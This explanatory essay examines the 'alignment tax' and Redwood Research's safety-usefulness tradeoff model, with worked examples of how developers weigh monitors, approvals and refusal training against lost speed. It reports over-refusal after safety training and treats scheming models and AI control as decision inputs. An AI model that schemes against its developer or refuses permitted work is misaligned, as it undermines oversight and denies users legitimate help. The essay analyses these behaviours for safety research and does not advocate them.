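# Safety and usefulness: weighing protection against cost when choosing which AI safety techniques to develop

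## What a safety technique costs

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train AI models and release them as products. These models can do harm through misuse, where a person uses one for something harmful such as writing malware, or through misalignment, where the model itself pursues something its developer did not intend. A safety technique is anything a developer does to a model or around it to make serious harm less likely. For example, the developer might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run a second model to monitor the first, or delay a release until testers have finished.

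Refusal training takes staff and data, a monitor takes extra inference compute (the computing power a model uses when it answers), and a late release costs revenue. Safety researchers have time to develop only some of the techniques they can think of, so they have reason to ask what a technique would cost a company as well as how much harm it would prevent. A technique that removes half of some danger and that every large developer uses may do more good than one that removes nearly all of it but that no company adopts. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, models the choice of technique as a tradeoff between safety and usefulness. Earlier writing about the cost of safety techniques starts from the idea of a tax.

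### The alignment tax

*Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write, defines the alignment tax (or safety tax) as the extra money, developer time and compute needed to build an aligned system rather than an unaligned one, plus any performance lost. "Aligned" means roughly that the system tries to do what people want. If there is no tax, aligning a system loses nothing, so nobody has a reason to release an unaligned one. At the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so a developer must choose between an unaligned system and no system. The entry places the actual tax somewhere between these extremes, which is a very wide range.

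The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) compares two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) One project hurries where it can but is careful enough to keep its chance of building an aligned system above 25%. The other takes every shortcut and ends up with an unaligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would take longer by at least 50% or two years, whichever is less.

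Yudkowsky argued mostly by analogy. Engineers check a space probe at great length because they cannot correct it after launch, and NASA has produced nearly bug-free code at about 100 times the usual cost per line. He also listed the sources of delay: extra components, longer approval paths for every change, deeper rounds of testing, and quick solutions that a careful team has to pass up. People who must approve a system's major actions also limit how fast it can work. The 50% figure was not measured. Yudkowsky proposed it for readers to vote on when no project of either kind existed, and he drew his comparisons from fields where one failure is ruinous. The list of delays is better supported today than the number, since AI companies now pay for approvals, tests and monitoring.

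Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made the term popular. His post *AI alignment landscape* presents the slides of a talk he gave in 2019 on how the parts of the field fit together. According to a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, posted beneath it, he applied the tax only to making AI systems aligned, not to making them competent or coping with their effects on the world. People have since used the word more loosely, and now also call a filter against misuse a tax.

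According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax*, Christiano saw two ways to respond. Developers can pay the tax, which requires someone to persuade individual companies that the extra cost is worth bearing, or to help a group of them coordinate so that none loses out by doing so. Or researchers can reduce the tax, either by speeding up work on kinds of AI that are already easy to align or by making the existing kinds easier to align. LessWrong describes the aim of this second approach as bringing the extra cost down to a level that developers would willingly accept.

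The two responses help each other. Even where a law requires a safety measure, a company weighs the cost of complying against the cost of evading, just as more people comply with an ordinary tax of 0.1% than with one of 80%. But if outsiders cannot check whether a company is using a measure, a government or a group of rival companies will struggle to hold the company to its promise, even if the measure costs little.

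### Three taxes and three kinds of competitiveness

A single figure for the tax doesn't show how a safety technique puts a system at a disadvantage. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes three ways an aligned system might lose to a rival. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as competing systems or better, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if its developer can finish it sooner than the others or not much later.

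Whether delay, price or quality matters most depends on how AI develops. Kokotajlo sketched one future in which the first AI system past a certain level improves itself so quickly that its owners gain a decisive advantage. A project that finishes 100 days later would lose, even if its system were twice as capable at half the price. In another sketch, AI systems take over the economy gradually, over decades, so 100 days hardly matter, while price and quality decide nearly everything. A safety proposal can therefore look good in one future and hopeless in another. For example, he guessed that training AI systems to hold human values would be slow to get right but cheap once it worked, which suits the gradual future but not the sudden one. He offered these as quick illustrations and did not claim that his scenarios were likely.

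*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI at the time, describes three taxes that alignment can impose on a developer. A performance tax is any loss in performance compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute, and pay for the people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model (one trained only on a large body of text) into one aligned enough to release.

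| Leike's tax | What the developer gives up | Kokotajlo's term |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Quality on some task | Performance; or cost, if the developer buys the quality back with more compute |
| Development | Staff time, compute for training, pay for human feedback | Cost, on the building side |
| Time to deployment | Weeks or months before release | Date |

The lists complement each other but use different baselines. Leike compares a model with the same model left unaligned, and Kokotajlo compares it with what rivals sell. A developer whose model is far ahead of the field could therefore accept a heavy tax in Leike's sense and still be competitive in Kokotajlo's, but a developer level with its rivals could not. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market like the one for language models, where customers can easily switch supplier.

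Leike's example was DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had. The safeguards hindered some legitimate uses, and the competitors attracted more users. Leike warned that this was only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways. In his view, even a company with no rivals loses money on each day of delay if customers would have paid for the unaligned model.

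Leike's post mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, and *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* (Orpheus16, 2023), a forum post, linked to it on 6 January 2023, so his figures date from the weeks between. He estimated that aligning InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, had cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop, though he called this guess "pretty rough". The work took about nine months the first time, and about three months by the time he wrote, because the team could reuse data and code.

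He did not expect that trend to continue by itself. He argued that once models do work that people find hard to judge, developers need new methods, such as having AI systems help with the judging. Speeding up the old process would not shorten that delay. One of his observations about development cost may have held up better than his numbers. He noted that aligning a model ten times larger takes about the same effort, so that work becomes a smaller share of the total cost as models grow.

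### Lost performance as extra compute

If a model's score on a mathematics test drops by three points after safety training, its developer still does not know what the drop will cost. Leike proposed converting the drop into the extra inference compute the aligned model needs to match the unaligned model's score. If it needs T% more, the alignment tax is T%.

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to improve performance by using more compute. The model writes n answers to the same question, and some procedure picks the best. Ignoring the compute used for picking, n answers take n times the compute of one. If the aligned model needs best-of-2 on every task and the unaligned model needs only one answer, the aligned model uses twice as much compute, so the tax is 100%.

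In Leike's next example, the model needs best-of-4 on 10% of its tasks and one answer on the rest. Average compute per task is then (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 4) = 1.3 units, a tax of 30%. Leike multiplied four by 10% and gave 40%, which mistakenly counts all four answers on the harder tasks as extra, even though the unaligned model would also have to write one of them. In general, if a share p of tasks needs best-of-n, the tax is p × (n − 1).

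The conversion works only where more attempts make up for the loss. If a model has lost an ability altogether, trying again will not recover it, and the tax on that ability is infinite. More attempts also don't help a customer whose legitimate request the model refuses every time.

A percentage of this kind also means little unless one knows what it is a percentage of. Leike's example is automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next AI system safe. Suppose the compute for this research, before any tax, costs 1% as much as developing the new system. A tax of 1,000% adds another 10%, bringing the total to 11% of the development cost. A large developer might well pay that. It might balk at a 10% tax on every answer it sells, because a rival can undercut it there, whereas nobody is competing to sell the research.

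The calculation holds only if each generation of AI systems is not much harder to align than the last. Otherwise the taxes compound. Leike also considered the case in which researchers need to find a lasting solution just once. He thought a tenfold or even hundredfold tax might then be acceptable, provided humanity could raise enough money in time to cover the full cost. He made an exception for delay, because developers have to slow down or pause if alignment research falls behind, and he expected that to be very hard for them to coordinate.

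### Taxes measured on reasoning models

Since 2025 researchers have measured the tax on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. It averaged 63.4% on three math and science tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of 1,000 harmful questions. They then trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers, trying two sets of examples.

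One set, DirectRefusal, had short, fixed reasoning followed by a flat refusal. After training on it, the model gave harmful answers to only 0.8% of the questions, but its accuracy fell to 32.5%. The underlying model had scored 40.8% before it was trained to reason, so the safety training removed more accuracy than the reasoning training had added. The other set, SafeChain, had long reasoning before each answer. Training on it reduced accuracy much less, to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the questions.

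Training on eight Nvidia H200 chips took about ten minutes for DirectRefusal and about fifteen for SafeChain. In Leike's terms, the development tax was close to zero but the performance tax was severe, and anyone who judged DirectRefusal by its training time would have picked the wrong technique.

Huang and colleagues wrote that the tradeoff seemed unavoidable, at least when safety training comes as a separate last step. A later experiment, which shared a researcher with theirs, suggests that much of the loss is avoidable. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. Training on DirectRefusal cut its average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. They suspected this was because other models or people had written the examples, and training a model on text it didn't write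 might pull it away from its own way of reasoning. So they had the model rewrite each example in its own words, kept the original wherever the rewrite went wrong, and trained on the result.

Accuracy rose to 48.7%, recovering about 30 of the 39 points lost. The model's average safety score fell from 99.5% to 96.3%, compared with 38.3% before any safety training. The accuracy gain depended heavily on the examples, though. With another set, STAR-1, the rewriting recovered only 3.4 points.

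These are modest models that university researchers trained for minutes or hours, and a company that mixes safety into a much longer training process may lose more or less usefulness. The loss still depends on the particular method used. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, reaches a similar view and recommends measuring safety and utility together rather than assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

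### Costs that test scores miss

How large a tax looks also depends on what the researchers count. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give it a formal definition. Let J be a model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks. The tax is then

tax = max(0, J before safety training − J after safety training)

Sun and colleagues designed a training method to bring the safety tax to zero. Training changes a model in many small steps, and at each step the method checks whether a change that improves safety would also lower the reasoning score. If so, it removes the conflicting part and keeps the rest. They describe the outcome as "effectively eliminating the safety tax", and by their definition they come close. A 7-billion-parameter model's average on tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%.

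The safety training made the model refuse far more harmless prompts. On three sets of such prompts, the original model refused 4.67%, the safety-trained model refused 47.67%, and a version with extra training against needless refusals refused 22.33%. The 64.8% appears to belong to the version that refused 47.67%, since its safety scores match. Test designers write these prompts to look dangerous, so most customers would get far fewer refusals, though a nurse asking about overdoses or a programmer asking about malware might get many. The formula leaves out these refusals because it counts only how well a model does on the reasoning tasks.

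Safety training can also make a model's answers worse without making it refuse more. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares answers from models with and without safety training, side by side and in several languages. On a test of especially tricky harmless requests, refusals explain most of the loss in quality. On two other tests, refusal rates barely differ in most settings, but the answers are still worse in ways that show up only in a side-by-side comparison. A company that tracks only refusals would miss this decline, though its customers might notice it.

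Safety techniques can also increase latency, the time a user waits. Best-of-4 quadruples the inference bill, but a company can run the four attempts at once, so the user waits little longer than for one. If a model first reasons about whether a request is safe, the user has to wait for that reasoning to finish. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares training methods with different drawbacks. One method adds safety reasoning, which raises inference costs. Another, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, leaves it refusing 31.6% of the harmless prompts in a standard test. Which drawback matters more depends on the product. A few extra seconds may not matter in an overnight research task but may be intolerable in a voice assistant.

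A safety technique can also create compliance overhead, which is extra work or inconvenience that falls on staff who did not choose the technique and never reaches customers. If a safety team requires a second person to approve every command that an AI agent runs on the company's computers, the team does little extra work, but engineers lose time throughout the day waiting for approval. Those engineers are the people most likely to ask for the rule to be removed. Yudkowsky's list of delays included several examples of compliance overhead, such as longer approval paths for each code change. Leike's development tax covers the cost of aligning the model but not the hours lost by an engineer on another project. Compliance overhead is therefore easy to leave out of an estimate, and it can lead a company to abandon a technique whose estimated cost was low. It also favours techniques that a safety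 team can run without asking anything of colleagues.

The last cost is upkeep. A filter that blocks dangerous requests needs new training data when people find ways around it, and someone has to answer the customers it blocks by mistake. When the company replaces the underlying model, staff have to test the technique again and perhaps rebuild it. Research papers tend to report the cost of making a technique work once, but a company that adopts it also has to pay for upkeep.

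### Negative taxes

Sometimes a safety technique makes a model more useful, so the tax is negative. InstructGPT is the standard example. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, which made it awkward to use because it might respond to a question by writing more questions. To make InstructGPT, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate sample answers written by people, then had people compare the model's outputs and trained it towards the ones they preferred. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

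Leike reports in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that people who compared answers to real users' prompts significantly preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Most of OpenAI's customers also chose InstructGPT over models of similar size without alignment training, and Leike thought they would probably still do so if OpenAI spent a lot of extra inference compute on those models.

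The same training had a positive tax on other tasks. While developing the first InstructGPT, OpenAI saw scores fall on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of the original training text into the new training recovered most of the loss, but not all of it. The same model could therefore be worse at translation and far better at what customers were paying for. Whether the tax is positive or negative depends on the task, and a company will naturally care most about the tasks that bring in money.

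Whether safety work holds back a developer's other work also depends on the amount. Some testing before release helps a developer find and fix problems in its product, and it would do that much even if it gave no thought to catastrophe. Past some point, further tests mainly take staff and compute away from the next model.

InstructGPT's negative tax may also reflect helpfulness more than safety. Following instructions is part of alignment, but it is the part that customers want, and a model can follow instructions very well while helping someone do harm. Leike noted that the comparison with GPT-3 left out content restrictions and other safeguards, which might carry a tax when they block legitimate uses. Developers have commercial reasons to build techniques that pay for themselves, and whether such techniques need help from outside researchers is a separate dispute. Content restrictions are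 harder to sell because they mostly protect people other than the customers they inconvenience.

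## What "usefulness" and "safety" mean to a developer

A developer with a slower or less capable model might lose customers, months of research, or the chance to keep ahead of a careless rival. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), Shlegeris calls whatever the developer gives up "usefulness". He offers several definitions, each with a matching definition of safety, because the right one depends on who is deciding and what they care about.

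Most of Shlegeris's definitions are for what he calls a rushed reasonable developer. This developer has the same beliefs and values as the safety advocate, but something forces it to keep building and deploying AI. For example, it may have a competitor a year behind and think it would be disastrous if that competitor caught up. He uses another definition for limited political will, where the developer cares less about the risk than the advocate does and the advocate has only some influence.

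Suppose a company is considering a check on its AI systems that would slow all its work by 5%. The check would lower the chance that the company's own AI causes a catastrophe from 10% to 8%. But the company would also respond more slowly to whatever its rivals build, so the chance that somebody else causes a catastrophe would rise from 20% to 21%. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Assume also that neither catastrophe makes the other more or less likely.

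The table applies Shlegeris's definitions to this check. One pair depends on whether the model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend while appearing to cooperate.

| Do developer and advocate agree? | Safety | Usefulness | What the check does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Chance that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe | Chance that nobody else causes one | Safety rises from 90% to 92%; usefulness falls from 80% to 79% |
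| Yes | As above | Speed of progress, compared with ignoring the risk from its own AI | Safety rises from 90% to 92%; usefulness falls from 100% to 95% |
| Yes | How well things go if the model is scheming | How well things go if it is not | Chance of catastrophe given scheming falls from 50% to 40%; usefulness falls by whatever the slower work costs |
| No | How good the outcome is by the advocate's standards | How good it is by the developer's | Depends on what each side believes and values |

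### Action risk and inaction risk

In this version of the tradeoff, safety means lowering action risk, the chance that the developer's own AI causes a catastrophe. Usefulness means lowering inaction risk, the chance that others cause a catastrophe that the developer might have made less likely by moving faster or deploying more. For instance, a developer could lower inaction risk by using its AI to fix security holes before attackers find them, or by producing safety research that its rivals can use.

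Both are probabilities of avoiding catastrophe, so the developer can multiply them. Without the check, the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe is 0.90 × 0.80 = 72.0%. With the check, it is 0.92 × 0.79 = 72.7%. A developer that thinks the two kinds of catastrophe are equally bad, and cares about nothing else, should adopt the check.

The margin is small, though. If the slowdown raised inaction risk to 22% instead of 21%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 0.92 × 0.78 = 71.8%, and the developer should refuse. Nobody can estimate risks like these to within a percentage point. A company could therefore refuse the check out of sincere concern about catastrophe or use that concern as an excuse. Any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can argue that slowing down would be dangerous, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong.

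Misuse doesn't fit these definitions well. Shlegeris's definition of safety covers only catastrophes that come directly from a model's misaligned actions. If a terrorist used the company's model to make a weapon, the terrorist would have caused the catastrophe. A filter against such requests would therefore count as a gain in usefulness under a literal reading. It makes more sense to treat misuse of the company's own model as action risk, since the company could have prevented it by not releasing the model.

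### Effective serial speed

A company can more easily notice that its work has slowed down than estimate how much the slowdown adds to the risk from rivals. Redwood Research therefore also defines usefulness as effective serial speed, a developer's rate of progress towards its goals relative to its rate if it completely ignored action risk. Shlegeris gives the example of a safety measure that slows a developer as much as a 20% serial slowdown of all its compute and labour would, leaving it at 80% of full speed. If the company in the earlier example takes no other precautions, its check reduces its speed from 100% to 95%.

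Even a developer that ignored action risk would fix bugs that annoy its customers and adopt any safety technique that made its staff faster. By this definition, these measures therefore don't reduce speed. Only precautions that the developer would drop if it stopped worrying about catastrophe can bring the figure below 100%.

Work is serial when each step has to wait for the one before it. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland compared imaginary companies with different amounts of serial time, staff and talent, to help estimate how much AI research would speed up if AI systems did all of it. One company has 4,000 employees and a year to work, while another has a week and 800 employees, none of them better than the median researcher at an AI company. Both have the same total compute. Greenblatt and Lifland guessed that the larger company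 would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything the smaller one achieved. Because the smaller company has less time, fewer staff and less talent, the guess doesn't show how much of the difference comes from time alone.

A developer that loses 5% of its resources may lose less than 5% of its speed. Greenblatt and Lifland assumed that growing from 800 to 4,000 employees multiplies useful labour by 5^0.7, or about three, rather than by five, because a bigger staff can't divide its work perfectly. On the same assumption, a company of 4,000 that moves 5% of its staff onto safety work loses about 3.5% of its useful labour, since 0.95^0.7 is about 0.965.

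Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly argues that progress also depends on the tools a company has for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. A company with more AI agents than it could coordinate might barely slow down if it lost 5% of them. But the article adds that a lack of research inputs has usually been the more important bottleneck, so the loss would probably slow most companies noticeably.

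How much usefulness is lost to a check also depends on what the check slows. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* defines a fivefold acceleration of research labour as one that helps an AI company as much as having its employees run five times faster. It adds that the research itself won't necessarily go five times faster. The same should be true of a slowdown. If a check makes engineers 5% slower but doesn't slow their overnight training runs, it probably reduces effective serial speed by less than 5%. The check in the example slows everything, so it reduces effective serial speed by the full 5%.

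The company cannot decide whether to adopt the check from these figures alone, because the two percentage points of safety it gains and the five of speed it loses cannot be compared directly. As Shlegeris notes, the developer also needs a model of how its speed affects the risk. The example uses a very simple one, in which a 5% slowdown adds one point to inaction risk. With that model, the company should adopt the check, as before.

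A real company would have to work this out from its position in the race. At 95% of full speed, a year's work takes about 19 days longer. A company whose nearest rival is a year behind can probably spare 19 days, but if the rival is three weeks behind, the delay uses up nearly all of its lead. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* describes a hypothetical developer, Magma, that is within a few months of the most advanced AI, and assumes that AI systems could take over AI research within three years. If reaching that point took Magma three years at full speed, the check would delay it by almost two months, which is a lot for a developer only a few months from the most advanced AI.

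The model should also cover the developer's own safety research, because a check that slows all of the company's work slows that research too. Rivals wouldn't slow down, so the company would have finished less safety research by the time they built something dangerous.

### If the model is scheming

Redwood Research works on AI control, which aims to stop an AI system from causing a catastrophe even if it is scheming. For this work, Shlegeris and his colleagues define safety as expected utility if the model is scheming, and usefulness as expected utility if it is not. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

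Suppose there is a 20% chance that the company's model is scheming, and that only a scheming model would cause a catastrophe. All of the 10% risk comes from those 20% of cases, so the chance of catastrophe given scheming is 10/20 = 50%. The check lowers it to 8/20 = 40%. This is the same change as the fall from 10% to 8%, although it sounds like a bigger improvement.

To decide about the check, the developer has to weight each case by its probability. Count an outcome with no catastrophe as 1 and any other outcome as 0. If the model is scheming, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 0.50 × 0.80 = 40.0% to 0.60 × 0.79 = 47.4%. If it is not scheming, the chance falls from 80% to 79%. The weighted total is then

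without the check: (0.2 × 40.0%) + (0.8 × 80%) = 72.0%

with the check: (0.2 × 47.4%) + (0.8 × 79%) = 72.7%

These totals match those in the comparison of action risk with inaction risk because both describe the same facts. If the other figures stay the same, the check stops being worthwhile once the chance of scheming drops below about 12%.

Shlegeris simplifies further by measuring safety only as the chance of catastrophe if the model is scheming. He assumes that this danger outweighs everything else at stake when a developer deploys a scheming model. In the example, this shortcut overstates the check's benefit, giving a gain of 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.7, because it leaves out catastrophes caused by rivals whenever the model is scheming. The shortcut is more accurate when a scheming model would be far more dangerous than anything a rival might do.

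Splitting the cases this way lets researchers who disagree about how likely scheming is still agree on how well a technique works against a scheming model and how much it reduces the usefulness of an honest one. They only need to agree on a probability when deciding whether to use the technique.

### When the developer and the advocate disagree

A developer that shared the advocate's beliefs and values would reach the same decision with any of these definitions if it did the full calculation. Many developers don't share those beliefs and values. For these cases, Redwood Research defines usefulness as utility according to the developer's own decision procedure (whatever the company is trying to achieve) and safety as utility according to the advocate (whatever the advocate wants the company to achieve).

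For an advocate who wants to avoid every catastrophe, whoever causes it, "safety" also includes inaction risk. The extra point of risk from rivals therefore counts against the check's safety rather than its usefulness. The advocate still favours the check because it raises the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.7 points. Shlegeris points out that safety and usefulness overlap, since neither the developer nor the advocate wants AI systems to take over.

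The developer may disagree because it has different beliefs. Suppose its leaders accept all the advocate's figures except the chance of scheming, which they put at 2% instead of 20%. They then estimate the risk from their own AI at 1% without the check and 0.8% with it. By their estimates, the check lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.99 × 0.80 = 79.2% to 0.992 × 0.79 = 78.4%, so they refuse it. New evidence about scheming could change their minds. Shlegeris expects that such a developer would be grateful for the evidence, because it would help the developer get what it already wants.

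Evidence would do less to persuade a company that has different values. Shlegeris gives the example of a developer that cares about commercial gains the advocate doesn't care about. Suppose the leaders accept all of the advocate's probabilities but expect the slowdown to cost $500 million in revenue. If they consider that loss as bad as a one-point rise in the chance of catastrophe, they will refuse the check, which lowers that chance by only 0.7 points. The company bears all of the lost revenue, whereas most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

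Few companies decide by calculating like this. A committee may approve a technique because a deadline has moved or reject it because one manager is on holiday, and pressure from regulators or the public can override what either side would have chosen. In such cases, the developer's decision procedure is hard to describe as a utility function.

### What is convenient for staff

An engineer who has to follow a new rule is unlikely to compare probabilities of catastrophe. Shlegeris writes that people at AI companies often complain that safety researchers suggest impractical things. He thinks that for staff trying to introduce techniques that require little from the company, usefulness may depend largely on what is convenient in practice, given how the company is organised.

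His earlier post *Ten people on the inside* (2025) describes a scenario in which a small group of employees worry about misalignment at a company that mostly doesn't. They have little compute or influence, so their techniques have to use little compute and add little compliance overhead.

By this standard, where the 5% slowdown falls matters a great deal. Approvals that take two hours of every engineer's 40-hour week create far more overhead than a check that the safety team runs alone, using compute diverted from experiments. Research might slow equally in both cases, leaving effective serial speed the same, but the company is more likely to drop the approvals.

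The same technique can also be more convenient at one company than at another. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* pointed out that some companies restrict the flow of information between teams. To inspect risky work at such a company, a safety team has to find someone willing to help on each team doing that work.

Another commenter, who drew on experience at Google, objected that almost no useful technique avoids disrupting someone's workflow, because even getting the information a technique requires usually means interrupting someone. The commenter made a partial exception for monitoring a company's internal AI systems after the fact, which would still make some people's work harder, but probably not by much. If the commenter is right, a safety team has to consider how much trouble each technique causes and for whom, rather than look only for techniques that cause none.

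### How usefulness differs from capability, profit and helpfulness

Capability is what a model is able to do. Shlegeris writes about the usefulness of a deployment, which also depends on what the developer lets the model do. A company might get little from a very capable programming model if staff aren't allowed to use it on sensitive code. A weaker model that they could use on all of the company's code might speed up their work more.

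GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, uses the related term "performance". Its *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* explores whether safety breakthroughs always lead to safer AI systems when developers compete. It considers a hypothetical discovery that lets companies align many of their systems with little loss of performance. Usefulness is broader than performance, because delay can also make a system less useful to a developer.

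Some developers count profit as part of usefulness, while others value it mainly as a means to an end. A rushed reasonable developer needs revenue to pay for the computing power to train its next model. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a leading AI company that would make very large sacrifices to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months. That company would presumably also lose revenue, but the roadmap describes the sacrifice as a delay.

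An action can raise usefulness while lowering profit. Suppose a company gives hospitals and power stations free use of a model that finds flaws in their software. The company gives up the fees, but attackers using a rival's model have fewer flaws to exploit. This lowers inaction risk, so the company has gained usefulness under the definition based on action and inaction risk.

Helpfulness to users also differs from usefulness to the developer, because the people who benefit most from a model may work for the developer. A company can speed up its research with a model that no customer ever sees, and a chatbot that customers love may not help the company's researchers at all. How useful the chatbot's helpfulness is to the company depends on whether the company cares about its customers for their own sake, for their money, or hardly at all.

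### Two hard cases

Suppose a company trains its chatbot to refuse questions about poisons. Parents and novelists complain, and some cancel their subscriptions. The company's researchers use an internal version without the refusals, so their work doesn't slow down. If the company's only goal is to advance its research, the refusals don't reduce its effective serial speed, at least until the lost subscriptions leave it with less money for computing power. Inaction risk also stays the same, unless the customers move to a less careful rival and help it grow. But if the company counts revenue as a goal in itself, the refusals have a cost as soon as customers cancel.

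Under the definition based on scheming, refusing customers' questions about poisons adds almost no safety, because it does little to stop a scheming model from causing a catastrophe. If the refusals prevent a poisoning, the benefit counts mostly as usefulness, in the cases where the model is not scheming. Shlegeris and his colleagues chose the definition for research on AI control, and it is a poor guide to safeguards against misuse.

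Now suppose that a company makes its own researchers wait two weeks for each new model while testers look for dangerous behaviour. Customers were going to get the model two months later anyway, so the wait doesn't delay their access. Say the company finishes a new model every 13 weeks, and each one makes its researchers 30% faster than the last did. Without the wait, they would do in 13 weeks what would have taken 13 × 1.3 = 16.9 weeks with the old model. With the wait, they do 2 + (11 × 1.3) = 16.3 weeks' worth, or about 3.6% less. That is a sizeable loss of effective serial speed, and it would grow if each new model helped the researchers more. The company loses no sales at first, though slower research may delay its later products.

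A sales team would probably accept the two-week wait and object to the refusals. A research team at the same company would probably do the opposite.

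## The tradeoff as a frontier and a budget

Even if a company knows how much each safety technique would reduce risk and usefulness, it still has to choose among them. In Shlegeris's model for Redwood Research, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, called its safety budget. Within that budget, it adopts the techniques that reduce risk most per unit of usefulness lost.

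Anyone who wants the developer to be safer then has two ways to help. Researchers can improve the techniques, so that the same sacrifice of usefulness yields more safety. Shlegeris describes this as pushing out the safety-usefulness frontier, the set of best available combinations, where the developer can gain safety only by giving up usefulness. Advocates can also persuade the developer to enlarge its budget. A slightly larger budget might allow another monitor, while a very large one might mean not training or releasing a model whose risks the developer can't control.

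The choice can be written as a small optimisation problem. Suppose technique i costs cᵢ, measured as a percentage of the developer's speed, and removes a fraction rᵢ of whatever risk remains. The developer chooses a set of techniques to

minimise: starting risk × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … , over the techniques it adopts

subject to: c₁ + c₂ + … ≤ safety budget

Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, because it resembles filling a bag of fixed size with the most valuable things that fit.

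### Three techniques and eight packages

In an invented example, a company has three techniques available. Technique A, a weekly review of what the company's AI agents have done, reduces risk by 10% and speed by 1%. Technique B, a second model that monitors the agents, reduces risk by 20% and speed by 4%. Technique C, a rule that a person must approve every risky action, reduces risk by 50% and speed by 15%.

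The cuts multiply. A leaves 90% of the risk and B leaves 80% of that, so together they leave 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, a cut of 28%. (Slowdowns compound in the same way, so all three techniques would really cost 19.2% of speed, but it is simpler to add the costs and call it 20%.)

| Techniques adopted | Speed given up | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| A | 1% | 10% |
| B | 4% | 20% |
| A and B | 5% | 28% |
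| C | 15% | 50% |
| A and C | 16% | 55% |
| B and C | 19% | 60% |
| A, B and C | 20% | 64% |

Every package in the table is on the frontier, because no other package removes as much risk for the same cost or less. A developer with a budget of 5 should adopt A and B, one with a budget of 15 should adopt C alone, and one with a budget of 20 can adopt all three. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 10%, these choices reduce it to 7.2%, 5% and 3.6% respectively.

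The developer with a budget of 15 could easily choose badly. A removes ten points of risk for each 1% of speed lost, B removes five, and C only about 3.3. If the developer adopts techniques in that order, it takes A and B and has 10 left, which isn't enough for C. It then cuts risk by 28%, when C alone would have cut it by 50%. To switch to C, it has to give up both A and B, and a company that has already built them may be reluctant to do so.

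The mistake matters less if the developer can use a technique partially. Suppose it can apply C to two thirds of its agents, for two thirds of the cost and two thirds of the benefit. It can then keep A and B, spend the remaining 10 on C, and cut risk by 52%. Monitoring can often be applied partially like this, but delaying a release until testers have finished usually can't.

Dividing percentage points of risk reduction by the percentage of speed lost also undervalues techniques that remove most of a danger. A technique that cuts risk by 90% and speed by 20% removes 4.5 points of risk for each 1% of speed lost, slightly less than B. But ten techniques like B would together cut risk by 89% and speed by 40%. Because the cuts in risk multiply, the fair comparison for a technique that removes a fraction r of the risk uses −ln(1 − r), which adds up across techniques. By that measure, the 90% technique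 achieves about twice as much as B for each 1% of speed lost, and C is much closer to B than the simple ratios suggest.

A single budget is a simplification, because a company may have compute to spare but no time, or the reverse. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) considers a case with two limits. A regulator wants to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible while an AI company passes through a dangerous period of rapid progress. Extra compute for safety research can come from customers or from the research that makes models more capable. The regulator caps the services that customers lose and lets each new level of capability arrive at most 12 months late.

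With a modest cap, taking compute from customers sacrifices less usefulness than slowing capability research, provided that customers can use the compute freed once the dangerous period ends. Each further cut to their share hurts them more, though, so with a large enough cap, slowing capability research sacrifices less. Similarly, the developer with a budget of 15 drops A and B for C. A larger budget can therefore call for different techniques, as well as more of them.

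In Gan's baseline, customers may lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period. At that level of loss, taking compute only from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best tested plan that also slows capability research lowers it by less than one further percentage point. These percentages follow from assumptions Gan took from a published scenario, and nobody has measured the underlying quantities.

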